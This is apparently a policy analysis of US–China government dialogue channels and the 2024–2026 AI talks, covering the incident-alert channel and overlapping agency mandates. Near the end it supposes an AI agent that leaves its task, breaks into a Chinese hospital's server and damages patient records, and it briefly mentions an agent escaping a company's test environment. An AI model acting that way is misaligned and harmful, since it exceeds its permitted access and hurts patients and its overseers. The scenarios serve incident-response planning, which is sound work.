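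### The working groups of 2023

Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and He Lifeng tried a smaller format in September 2023, with two groups. Treasury officials discussed the economy with China's Ministry of Finance in one and financial stability with China's central bank in the other. The financial group practised how the two countries would handle the failure of a large international bank. In August 2024 the Treasury and the central bank exchanged letters on whom to contact during a period of financial stress. The result was modest, but the much larger S&ED had been too general to settle this practical question.

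Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and her Chinese counterpart, Wang Wentao, had set up two other arrangements in August 2023. One was a working group on commercial issues, which included company representatives and met in Washington and Tianjin in 2024. The other was an exchange of information on enforcing export controls, which began in Beijing on August 29, 2023. Raimondo insisted that American officials would explain their rules but not negotiate over them. That limit made the exchange easier to defend in Washington but gave China's commerce ministry little reason to value it. It is unclear whether the exchange still meets.

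An older arrangement offered both sides more. Since 2004 MOFCOM has helped arrange for American officials to visit Chinese companies and check how they use controlled goods. BIS puts foreign companies it cannot check on an Unverified List, which makes it harder for them to buy American technology. A week before Raimondo's trip, BIS took 27 Chinese organisations off the list after completing its checks. MOFCOM could give the inspectors access, and BIS could change the list without a new policy from the White House.

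### Kerry and Xie

Kerry, a former Secretary of State and an old friend of Biden's, became the president's climate envoy in January 2021. China brought back Xie Zhenhua, who had negotiated with the Obama administration before the 2015 Paris Agreement and already knew Kerry well. The two produced a joint declaration at the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021 and set up a working group.

Their friendship did not keep China from suspending the climate talks in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. China suspended several military channels at the same time. Biden and Xi restarted the climate talks when they met in Bali that November, more than a year before the military talks resumed.

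In the Sunnylands statement of November 2023, China agreed that its climate targets for 2035 would cover all greenhouse gases, not only carbon dioxide. Kerry and Xie both left their posts early in 2024, and their successors kept the working group going until Trump returned to office. In September 2025, eight months after the channel closed, Xi kept the promise by announcing a 2035 target that covered all greenhouse gases, though China might have done this anyway.

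China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in an essay contest, argues that climate cooperation relied heavily on support from top leaders and shrank when Trump withdrew that support in his first term. The same thing happened in 2025. The essay contrasts this with unofficial AI research exchanges, which are funded by private foundations and continued through both changes of president.

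### The Science and Technology Agreement

President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the science and technology agreement in Washington on January 31, 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. It set common terms, later including rules on intellectual property, and let individual agencies sign protocols with their counterparts. The agencies eventually signed about 30, on subjects such as farming, earthquakes, weather and nuclear physics. The agreement provided no money, and each agency paid for its own share of the work.

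One of the best-known results came from the American CDC and Beijing Medical University. In the 1990s they followed almost 250,000 pregnancies in China and found that women who took a daily folic acid pill were much less likely to have babies with serious defects of the brain or spine. The finding helped persuade governments to add folic acid to food. Once the two institutions had permission to work together, they needed little from the White House or China's leaders.

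The governments renewed the agreement about every five years, usually with little notice. By 2023 many in Congress thought it helped a rival. Republican members of the House committee on China urged the State Department to let it expire. Among other examples, they cited a 2018 project in which American and Chinese weather agencies launched balloons together. That project looked awkward after the balloon crisis of February 2023. The Biden administration extended the agreement twice, by six months each time, while it negotiated changes. The agreement lapsed on August 27, 2024.

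The two governments signed a new version of their science and technology agreement on December 13, 2024, which runs for five years from August 2024. According to the State Department, it covers only basic research between government bodies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI and quantum computing. It also adds protections for researchers' safety and requires both sides to share data on equal terms. Universities and companies can still work together outside the agreement, subject to export controls and other laws, but government agencies would need a different legal basis for joint research on AI safety.

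There have been few signs of new work under the agreement since then. Other American rules have also reduced what it can be used for, including the July 2026 ban on federal funding for life sciences research in China. The agreement does not oblige either government to pay for anything, so the United States can leave it in force while doing very little under it.

### The channel that Bessent and He lead

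The economic and trade consultation mechanism began with a tariff emergency. In Geneva in May 2025, the two sides each agreed to cut tariffs by 115 percentage points, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) of May 12. Some of the cuts were to last only 90 days, which gave the two sides a deadline for meeting again. Further rounds followed in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur that year, and in Paris, Seoul, and New York and Washington in 2026.

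The Chinese team has combined political access with experience. He Lifeng is a longtime associate of Xi, and two vice ministers, Li Chenggang of commerce and Liao Min of finance, accompanied him in Geneva. Fortune (2025) reported that some observers had thought He Lifeng less experienced internationally than his predecessor, Liu He. The two vice ministers made up for much of that. Liao had also led the Chinese side of Yellen's economic working group, so the new channel kept some of the people from the old one.

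The leads also talk between rounds. In a video call of more than an hour in July 2026, Bessent pressed He to keep China's promises on rare earths and farm goods, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). In what seems to have been the same call, China expressed "serious concern" about new American restrictions, according to The Star's *China voices ‘serious concern’ over new US curbs in trade talks* (2026).

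The two governments have described the same settlement on rare earths very differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on that autumn's deal lists a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" current and proposed export controls on them. But China suspended only its newest controls and kept the earlier licences. By May 2026 the White House was describing a more modest promise, that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of yttrium, scandium and other minerals.

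The rest of the truce also runs only until January 10, 2027. The Ministry of Commerce said on September 28, 2026 that it hoped senior officials would find a way to extend it again before the end of the year. The September round also included the first session of the AI Dialogue.

### The Boards of Trade and Investment

Trump and Xi agreed to create the two boards in Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the Board of Trade as managing trade in "non-sensitive goods" and the Board of Investment as a forum for discussing investment. The leaders announced the boards before their officials had worked out the details. In June the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) was still asking the public how often the Board of Trade should meet, how it should change the list of goods and how the two governments should share trade data.

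China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) places both boards under the existing consultation mechanism. On September 28 it announced that the two teams had agreed on the Board of Trade's tasks and structure but would publish them later. It did not name a chair for either board. Below the boards, MOFCOM and USTR jointly lead a working group on agriculture that includes regulators from both countries, according to Xinhua's *Eighth round of China-U.S. economic and trade consultations yields positive consensus* (2026). Including regulators is sensible because trade negotiators can agree to let in more beef, but food safety officials have to approve the slaughterhouses.

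The main result so far is a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Tariffs on around 90% of the products would fall to "most-favoured-nation" rates, which each country charges most of its trading partners. The two governments are to make the cuts at the same time, after each completes its own legal procedures. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026) reported that the Board of Trade discussed the plan at its first meeting, held by video on November 13. The agriculture group met in Beijing on November 23 and 24 and discussed regulation and market access, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first agricultural working group meeting under Board of Trade* (2026) mentions no specific agreement.

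The Board of Investment has moved more slowly. It had held no formal talks by mid-August, and experts blamed disagreements between the administration and Congress over Chinese investment, according to Sing Tao Daily's *投資委員會成立數月無進展 習特會成果卡關* (2026). In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the board was meant to give American companies a place to raise problems with market access and Chinese companies more predictable treatment, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Predictable treatment will be hard for the Treasury to deliver alone, since Congress has been tightening the rules on investment between the two countries.

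Greer claimed in May, in remarks USTR published, that the United States had "never had a board of trade" with China. The name is new, and so is the plan to manage a fixed value of trade. But the JCCT was also a government forum for trade disputes, with working groups below it, and MOFCOM and USTR took part in both. Fortune (2026) noted after the summit that the two leaders offered few details on how the boards would differ from existing dialogues.

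### Meetings or results?

USTR is now one of the harshest official critics of the older dialogues. In its *Request for Comments on the Scope and Operation of a Mechanism* (2026), it argues that from 2006 Washington combined World Trade Organization cases with high-level dialogues, and that by 2016 both had proved "incapable of securing significant changes" in how China ran its economy. It also blames earlier presidents for not supporting enforcement. USTR was making the case for Trump's tariffs and a new board, so it is not a neutral source, but the unfinished investment treaty and the repeated orders on government purchasing support part of its complaint.

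Tariffs combined with a detailed agreement did not solve the problem either. USTR praises the Phase One deal of January 2020, in which China promised to buy large amounts of American goods and services. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that China bought only 58% of what it had promised for 2020 and 2021. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, especially in travel, but China fell short even though the deal had the enforcement system that the earlier dialogues lacked.

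Defenders of the dialogues judge them partly by what happened in emergencies. Paulson, who had used the economic dialogue to get to know China's senior officials, spoke to them often during the 2008 financial crisis. China held a great deal of debt issued by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies then close to failure. In his memoir, *On the Brink*, Paulson recounts learning that Russian officials had suggested to the Chinese that both countries sell this debt to put pressure on Washington, and that the Chinese had declined. The Chinese had strong financial reasons to refuse, so the episode doesn't prove that the dialogue worked, but it does show why a Treasury secretary would want to know senior Chinese officials before a crisis.

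Supporters also argue that an annual meeting forces ministries to settle matters they would otherwise put off. The evidence on this is poor, partly because the American agencies kept poor records. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, found that the agencies needed to report more clearly on whether China had kept the promises it made at the JCCT and the S&ED.

The 2026 promises are easier to check, and early results were mixed. China agreed in May to buy 200 Boeing aircraft, but four months later the orders had not appeared, according to ABC News' *Fulfilling earlier US-China agreements is a work in progress* (2026), an Associated Press story. China had renewed the registrations of American beef plants, but technical problems still held up the meat at Chinese ports. An American agriculture official expected China to buy about $30 billion of farm goods a year,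 but his department forecast $21.5 billion for the 12 months from October. Sara Schuman, a former American trade negotiator with China, thought the main result of Xi's September visit was "that the trip is happening".

Before that visit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, similarly urged Trump to judge the summit by what China did and not by "symbolic deliverables". That test is fair, and it applies to American claims too. On November 19 Trump credited the Board of Trade with bringing "greater balance" to the relationship (Renshaw and Singh, 2026, *Trump says Board of Trade has brought 'greater balance' to US-China ties*). The board had held its first official meeting six days earlier. The American goods deficit with China had already fallen by about 32% in 2025, to $202 billion, a drop USTR attributed to tariffs.

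### Why did some channels last?

A sponsor close to the leader helps a channel to start and to reach agreements. Kerry could speak for Biden, and He Lifeng can speak for Xi on trade. But a channel that relies on such a person is vulnerable when that person or the leader leaves office. The Science and Technology Agreement had leaders' support in 1979 and then ran for decades with little attention from them. It outlasted the break in high-level contacts after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

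The agencies' ability to carry out a decision explains a channel's results better than its survival. The folic acid study and the removals from the Unverified List needed only bodies that already had the necessary money, staff and powers. Promises about government purchasing and aircraft, which depended on provinces or airlines, moved slowly. The financial working group also brought together the right agencies, but it still stopped in January 2025.

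A narrow task seems to help officials agree on something useful, but it gives little protection against suspension. The climate talks had a much narrower subject than the S&ED, and China still suspended them over Taiwan. The present mechanism began with tariffs but has expanded to cover farm goods, investment, financial services, flights and AI, and it has lasted so far.

The present mechanism has another advantage over most of the older dialogues, because each government can quickly hurt the other if the talks stop. Tariffs and rare earth controls return when the truce expires, so Bessent and He have had to keep meeting to extend it. That pressure probably explains their eight rounds better than the mechanism's design does. It may not help with subjects such as AI, where neither side faces a similar deadline.

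There are too few cases to distinguish between these explanations with much confidence. Five of the six older channels stopped, or appear to have stopped, around a change of American president, in 2017 or 2025. The Science and Technology Agreement survived both changes, perhaps because dozens of agencies had their own reasons to keep it and a signed text gave it a fixed term. The consultation mechanism has had the same two leads since it began, so it has not yet been through such a change.

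## Who has led the official AI talks since 2024?

American national security officials and Chinese diplomats led the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. In 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who already ran the trade talks, took over the AI talks. Each group has held one confirmed working session, and most of the announcements have come from meetings between the two countries' leaders.

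| Meeting | American lead | Chinese lead | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 14, 2024 | Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center | Yang Tao | An exchange of views |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Donald Trump | Xi Jinping | Agreement to start new government talks |
| New York, September 20, 2026 | Scott Bessent | He Lifeng | Agreement to keep talking; an American proposal for incident alerts |
| Washington, September 23–25, 2026 | Trump | Xi | The AI Dialogue and the AI incident channel |
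| Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | Trump | Xi | An understanding on military AI, according to Bessent |

### Geneva, May 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and their officials took six months to arrange the first round. Chhabra handled technology on the National Security Council (NSC) staff, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

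Each government usually publishes its own short account of such a meeting, called a readout. China's readout of the Geneva talks lists five other Chinese participants: the office of the Party's foreign affairs commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the NDRC, the CAC and the industry ministry, MIIT. Together they covered most of China's civilian AI policy. The list does not include the police, the intelligence service or the armed forces.

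The U.S. Commerce Department probably also took part, although only China's readout lists it. The NSC's statement named only Chhabra and Center, who came from the White House and the State Department, but it was not presented as a full list, and China had no obvious reason to invent a participant. The readout does not identify the Commerce officials. They could have come from the AI Safety Institute, which knew about testing models, or from the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose export rules China wanted to change.

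The NSC reported that American officials had explained their approach to AI safety and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China reported that its officials had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and called for the United Nations to be the main forum for global rules. Both governments accepted that AI brings opportunities and risks. They did not issue a joint statement, set up a working group or fix a date for another meeting.

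Before the meeting, American officials narrowed the agenda by telling reporters that their restrictions on technology were not open to negotiation. Yang's role suggests that Beijing saw the meeting largely as part of its relations with the United States, since his department specialized in North America while his American counterparts were technology specialists.

### Why no second meeting followed

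One explanation is that the US officials involved left. Asia Society noted that Center's post disappeared after Trump took office in January 2025. Chhabra also left the government and later joined the AI company Anthropic, and the administration cut the NSC staff heavily in May 2025. A Chinese official who wanted to continue the Geneva talks that summer would have had trouble identifying a US counterpart.

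The change of president does not explain why there was no second AI meeting in the eight months before it, when both Americans were still in government. In August 2024 National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Beijing. According to China's readout, they planned a video call between military commanders in the near future and a second AI meeting "at an appropriate time". The AI meeting never took place, but the commanders spoke about two weeks later, so the two governments could evidently arrange a conversation quickly when both wanted one.

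The other explanation is that the two sides wanted different things from the talks. The Americans hoped to discuss the dangers of advanced models but not access to chips. China wanted relief from the restrictions and a larger role for the United Nations, and it got neither in Geneva. The timing fits this explanation better, although Beijing may also have been waiting to see who would win the American election in November.

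Despite the two countries' clashing aims, Biden and Xi agreed on their statement about AI and nuclear weapons that November, without another meeting of the Geneva group.

The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, also had little interest in reviving the talks. In February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. Disagreement over aims probably stopped the talks under Biden, and the change of staff and policy kept them from restarting under Trump.

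### The agreement in Beijing, May 2026

When Trump travelled to Beijing in May 2026, his administration was already preparing an executive order, which he signed in June, because it was worried about the cyber capabilities of new models. China announced after the summit that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI. The White House's May 17 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), did not mention the dialogue.

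Bessent spoke publicly that month about what the talks should achieve, so the omission was not a denial. The fact sheet promoted benefits for American workers, farmers and industry, and a promise to discuss AI with China may not have suited that purpose. Still, only one side had initially put the agreement in an official text. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists from Stanford's DigiChina, described the promise of the summit's new channels as uncertain.

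Liao Min, the vice minister of finance who had worked with the Treasury since 2023, reportedly helped with the preparations. But when China later described the New York session, it named He as the lead and did not mention Liao.

In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the first session would be held before Xi's visit to Washington, though the two sides had not yet settled the dates. They expected to discuss the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by competing to build them. Asia Times (2026) reported that they were also likely to discuss intellectual property protection.

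Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators speculated that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that July. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls further whatever happened in the talks, which it did in November, when the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad.

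On September 7, a reporter from the French news agency AFP asked China's foreign ministry whether the talks would take place in the middle of the month and what China expected from them. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied only that the two sides were in contact about AI, according to Phoenix TV's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？外交部回应* (2026).

### The New York session

Bessent and He met at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters on September 20, during the eighth round of trade talks. Bessent proposed a way for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. This is weak evidence, from a single session, against the Fudan University prediction in May that the choice of trade negotiators would pull the AI talks toward export controls.

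The proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The two sides agreed to continue their talks on AI safety. Experts quoted in the article said the two countries could cooperate on shared weaknesses, such as poor cybersecurity, and on crisis procedures. But the meeting came amid accusations of AI theft, and mistrust would make it hard to exchange anything sensitive.

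The two governments took several days to confirm that they had agreed on the alerts. Stanciuc wrote on September 21 that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. Later that day, Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) quoted Bessent as telling CNBC that the two sides had already agreed to open a hotline for AI security incidents. He also said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss the risks and how to communicate about them.

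On September 24, He Yadong, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), said that He Lifeng and Bessent, as the leads for their countries, had held their first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. He Yadong added that the two sides would stay in close contact about further work under the mechanism. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reproduces the statement, which does not mention a hotline or name any other participants in the AI session.

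MOFCOM's description placed AI inside the trade channel and made the Geneva meeting part of a separate series. In 2024 the foreign ministry had also called its meeting the first session of a government dialogue on AI. The new talks were therefore not formally required to continue from where the old ones had stopped, and only the NDRC, the CAC and the other Chinese participants from 2024 could provide continuity. It is not clear whether Beijing sent any of them to New York.

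### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi's state visit lasted from September 23 to 25. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit in California, noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, though before the leaders met, American officials had announced plans for an incident line. They argued that the two governments needed to get into the habit of talking before a crisis came.

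The White House published its results late that night in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). About seven hours later, the Chinese foreign ministry posted an English list of eight "deliverables and understandings". AI was the seventh, between police cooperation and the loan of two pandas to the Atlanta zoo. News coverage of the American text, including ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), allows a comparison of the main points:

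| Point | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of advanced AI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |

The two accounts agree on the incident channel, the most practical part. They differ most visibly over what to call the technology. The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News noted, but China's list uses "AI" throughout and includes no agreement about terms. The difference may be only stylistic, but it could cause trouble if someone later had to decide whether an ordinary program, such as one that runs a power grid, fell within the scope of the talks.

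The difference in scope supports the same conclusion. "Advanced AI" suggests the most capable models, while "AI" could also include deepfakes, job losses or the use of simpler systems in weapons. Chinese officials have usually preferred a broad agenda that also covers the benefits of AI for poorer countries, and their wording allows for one.

China's list is also less clear than MOFCOM about where the dialogue belongs. The fifth item covers the consultation mechanism and names the Board of Trade as one of its results. The AI Dialogue has a separate item, which does not mention the mechanism, He Lifeng or any ministry. The drafters may just have sorted the results by subject, but the text would also let Beijing move the dialogue to another ministry later without contradicting what Xi and Trump agreed.

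However, the phrase "next exchange" implies that the New York session counted as part of the new dialogue. If so, the dialogue already had two leads and one completed session when the leaders created it.

### Who answers for the dialogue in Beijing?

On September 28, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue exchanges with the United States through the government dialogue on AI and other frameworks. According to Xinhua, he linked this to building the "constructive" relationship the two leaders had announced, and again called for the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI. The ministry had taken similar positions in Geneva. If Beijing treats the dialogue as part of the wider relationship, it may suspend the talks when that relationship deteriorates, as it did with the climate talks in 2022.

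Ten days later, on October 8, the ministry was less willing to answer questions about the talks. A Bloomberg reporter asked when the first meeting of the new dialogue would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese department but did not name it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

MOFCOM is the most likely candidate, since it had announced the New York session and handles publicity for the trade talks. A ministry that ran the talks would not normally send reporters elsewhere, so Mao's answer is fairly good evidence that the foreign ministry had lost the lead it held in 2024, though she may only have been avoiding a question about a date that nobody had settled. The foreign ministry still comments on the purpose of the dialogue, but another body controls the arrangements.

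The most detailed Chinese account of the plans for November came from neither ministry. Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, and Beijing often uses it to signal its position on trade. On October 2, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* quoted a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to make progress on specific issues in November. The article suggested three:

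- They could discuss how to classify and grade AI risks, beginning with what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
- They could settle how to report incidents, including which ones to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a government fails to report.
- They could place AI governance in a broader framework in which China participates fully and more countries have a voice.

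Only the remark about timing comes directly from the negotiator, so the three topics may be the outlet's own ideas. The first two would suit American officials reasonably well. The Chinese side could bring the grades in China's AI Safety Governance Framework as a draft. The third topic repeats a disagreement from Geneva, where the Chinese delegation also wanted the United Nations to lead.

A penalty for failing to report would be new. It would also be hard to enforce, because a government could hide an incident at one of its own companies, and the other government would often learn of it only through espionage it did not want to reveal. The two sides might do better to begin with incidents that are already public, so they could at least practise contacting each other.

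Yuyuan Tantian also interviewed Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who expected the federal government to move slowly and thought California could try cooperation first. California already requires companies to report incidents, but it cannot represent the United States in a crisis. McNerney's suggestion is therefore more useful for deciding what a report should contain than who in Beijing should receive it.

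### Bessent's plans for November

In a speech on November 10 about the coming exchange, Bessent said the United States and China would go on competing in AI but needed to work together to reduce the risks and avoid misunderstandings. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries were to use the dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

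Sharing test methods was a more ambitious aim than anything in the September announcements, and Bessent would have needed people from CAISI or the NSA to carry it out.

Bessent's description of the alerts had also changed. In September he reportedly proposed a system for incidents that threaten national security, while the leaders' announcements referred only to "AI incidents". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that he wanted each side to be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models.

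Each version would cover different cases. An AI agent's escape from a company's test environment might be serious without threatening national security if it did no damage. If criminals in a third country used a freely available Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Washington would probably know before Beijing did. A rule requiring each government to warn about its own models would then put the duty on Beijing, which would have less information.

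### What happened in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's readout, which Xinhua published the same day, includes one sentence on AI, in which Xi called on the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely against safety risks and to always keep AI under human control. The readout does not mention a session of the AI Dialogue or the incident channel.

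Bessent gave a more specific account on CNBC the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Lawder and Chiacu reported that he also called the agreement separate from the competition over AI, and that he wanted American companies to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

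The Chinese readout does not confirm the agreement that the American lead announced. Xi's remark about human control applies to AI in general and does not mention the armed forces, and the readout presents it as his own appeal to both countries, not as something the leaders had agreed. The reverse happened in May, when China announced an AI agreement that the White House left out of its fact sheet. The leaders may well have agreed on the principle in conversation, since it is close to what Xi said. Without a shared text, though, Chinese officers could reasonably disagree with Bessent about what counts as a "major" action.

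It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange promised for November. Bessent had expected it to happen in Shenzhen, and he travelled there with Trump. Neither the Chinese readout of the leaders' meeting nor the Reuters account of Bessent's interview describes one. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese magazine Caixin on November 24, Abiri (2026) proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Caixin's photo caption for the essay still described the next dialogue as set for November and gave no result.

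Bessent and He may have talked privately without publishing an account, the two governments may have treated the leaders' own conversation as the exchange, or officials may have postponed the meeting. The week was a bad time for a technical discussion because the United States had just tightened its chip rules and Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over an alleged Chinese spy. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng that it was easier to show results in farm trade than in AI and chips. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be a natural occasion to reschedule.

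The incident channel has a similar gap. As of November 17, EconoTimes found nothing in the public statements about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Bessent and He could call each other, but neither is likely to learn of an incident first, and both would need specialists to judge a warning. The list of emergency contacts that the Treasury and China's central bank exchanged in 2024 could serve as a model. An AI list would need at least one technical official on each side who could answer at night and had permission to talk to the other government.

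## How do overlapping mandates complicate coordination?

Almost every issue the AI talks might cover falls under several agencies in each country. The table gives the closest match for each issue as of December 2026.

| Issue | Main U.S. body | Main Chinese body | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation | No single regulator; the NSA leads voluntary reviews | CAC | The CAC can keep a service off the market |
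| Model testing | CAISI | CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other CnAISDA members | A government agency faces a loose network |
| Standards | NIST, with private standards bodies | TC260 | Private committees write most American standards |
| Industrial policy | Commerce and Energy departments | NDRC and MIIT | No American body plans the economy |
| Export controls | BIS | MOFCOM | BIS is one bureau, while MOFCOM is a ministry that joins the trade talks |
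| Biosecurity | HHS, with OSTP for DNA screening policy | National Health Commission | No Chinese body has a published mandate to screen DNA orders |
| Military risk | Defense Department | Central Military Commission | Americans usually meet the defence minister, who commands no forces |
| Cyber incidents | CISA and the FBI | CNCERT and the MPS | The NSA and the MSS know more, but are often the suspects |

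### Too many agencies in charge

In Washington, several agencies want to decide when a frontier model is too dangerous to release. The National Cyber Director tried to take the lead in the spring of 2026. The June order gave the NSA the main decision, and Asia Society expected the NSA to insist on a major role in how and when companies release models. Commerce used its export powers against Anthropic the same month. In October, Trump put a new coordinating force under the Director of National Intelligence. A Chinese official asking which American to call about a dangerous model could have received a different answer in May, June and October.

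Chinese agencies compete too. After the Geneva talks of 2024, a commenter on Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, wrote that agencies were still competing to lead on AI. The commenter predicted that one agency would coordinate the others for a long time without leading them. This was one person's opinion, but it closely resembles what Sheehan later heard about the NDRC.

Overlapping mandates make it hard to choose a delegation. If every agency with a claim takes part, they all have to approve each position. If some are left out, they may later refuse to carry out what the others agreed to.

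### Expertise without authority

Asia Society's "expertise-authority gap" concerns the quality of decisions. To judge a frontier model, an official has to interpret test results, notice unexpected abilities and work out how the danger depends on the way people use the model. Asia Society argues that this takes regular contact with the leading AI companies, which in the U.S. government only CAISI really has. The security agencies are better at assessing foreign threats and software flaws. In talks with China, CAISI's staff could therefore propose a sensible danger threshold, but only more powerful officials, who could not judge the threshold themselves, could commit the government to it.

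China has a similar gap. Members of CnAISDA test models but have no power to stop a release. They also seem to work less closely with Chinese AI companies than CAISI does with American ones.

Asia Society concludes that approval from the two leaders creates "a channel, not a process". Its main example is the Geneva channel, which it says collapsed primarily because diplomats and White House generalists ran it. That explanation is doubtful because both American leads specialised in technology, China brought the CAC, MIIT and three other bodies, and the talks had stalled months before the Americans left office. The June 2026 order is better evidence of a gap between authority and technical expertise. Asia Society says security agencies lead the order's classified tests in coordination with CAISI, although CAISI has the most expertise in testing frontier models.

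Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also sees a gap between expertise and authority, but sees it between governments and the companies, universities and AI safety groups that have most of the knowledge. If Xiao is right, giving CAISI more power would help only a little, and officials would still need a quick way to reach a company's engineers.

### Rank, promises and blacklists

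Differences in rank can delay even a phone call, as happened in 2021 when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to a vice chair of the Central Military Commission and China offered its defence minister instead.

Negotiators also make promises that other agencies must keep. The understanding on military AI that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in November will have little effect until the Pentagon and the Central Military Commission write it into their own rules. Similarly, China's Ministry of Commerce may start handling a sensitive technology case, but Asia Society notes that higher-ranking bodies such as the NDRC can still step in.

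Sometimes one country has blacklisted the other's obvious experts. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is one of the few Chinese institutions that Asia Society credits with real skill in evaluating models, but the United States put it on the Entity List in 2025. Americans may still meet its staff and discuss published research, though they would need a licence to give it technology covered by the export rules, which could include unpublished testing software. China could avoid the problem by sending someone else, such as Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and has served on a United Nations advisory body on AI. Asia Society is watching whether Zeng joins the Chinese team.

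The choice of lead ministry can also change what the two sides discuss. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, an essay published after the Geneva talks, connects China's choice of its North America department with its officials' resistance to separating AI risks from export controls.

The move to the trade mechanism in 2026 tied AI talks to the trade calendar, so a tariff dispute could now derail the two governments' AI meeting as well. The two arms control departments would formally be a closer match, but they would probably treat AI as a weapon, which suits nuclear command better than the release of a commercial chatbot.

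### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent one winter evening. The agent looks for data on drug prices, finds a flaw in a Chinese hospital's web server and breaks in. It damages some patient records along the way. A fairly quick response might go like this:

| Hour | Beijing time | Washington time | Who learns of it | Who may disclose it, and to whom |
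|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wed. 9 a.m. | Tue. 8 p.m. | Nobody | Nobody yet |
| 2 | 11 a.m. | 10 p.m. | Hospital staff, who suspect criminals | The hospital must report a serious incident within one hour if it counts as critical infrastructure, or four if not |
| 6 | 3 p.m. | Wed. 2 a.m. | Provincial officials, the police and CNCERT, which traces the traffic to an American cloud company | The hospital needs official approval to give its data to the FBI |
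| 10 | 7 p.m. | 6 a.m. | The heads of the CAC and the MPS, and probably the MSS | Senior leaders decide whether to call Washington |
| 14 | 11 p.m. | 10 a.m. | The Treasury or the FBI, depending on who calls | Either can ask other agencies and the cloud company for help |
| 20 | Thu. 5 a.m. | 4 p.m. | The AI company, which finds the agent and stops it | The company may tell the hospital, but no general federal law requires it to |
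| 26 | 11 a.m. | 10 p.m. | Beijing, which hears that it was an accident | Both governments decide what to tell the public |

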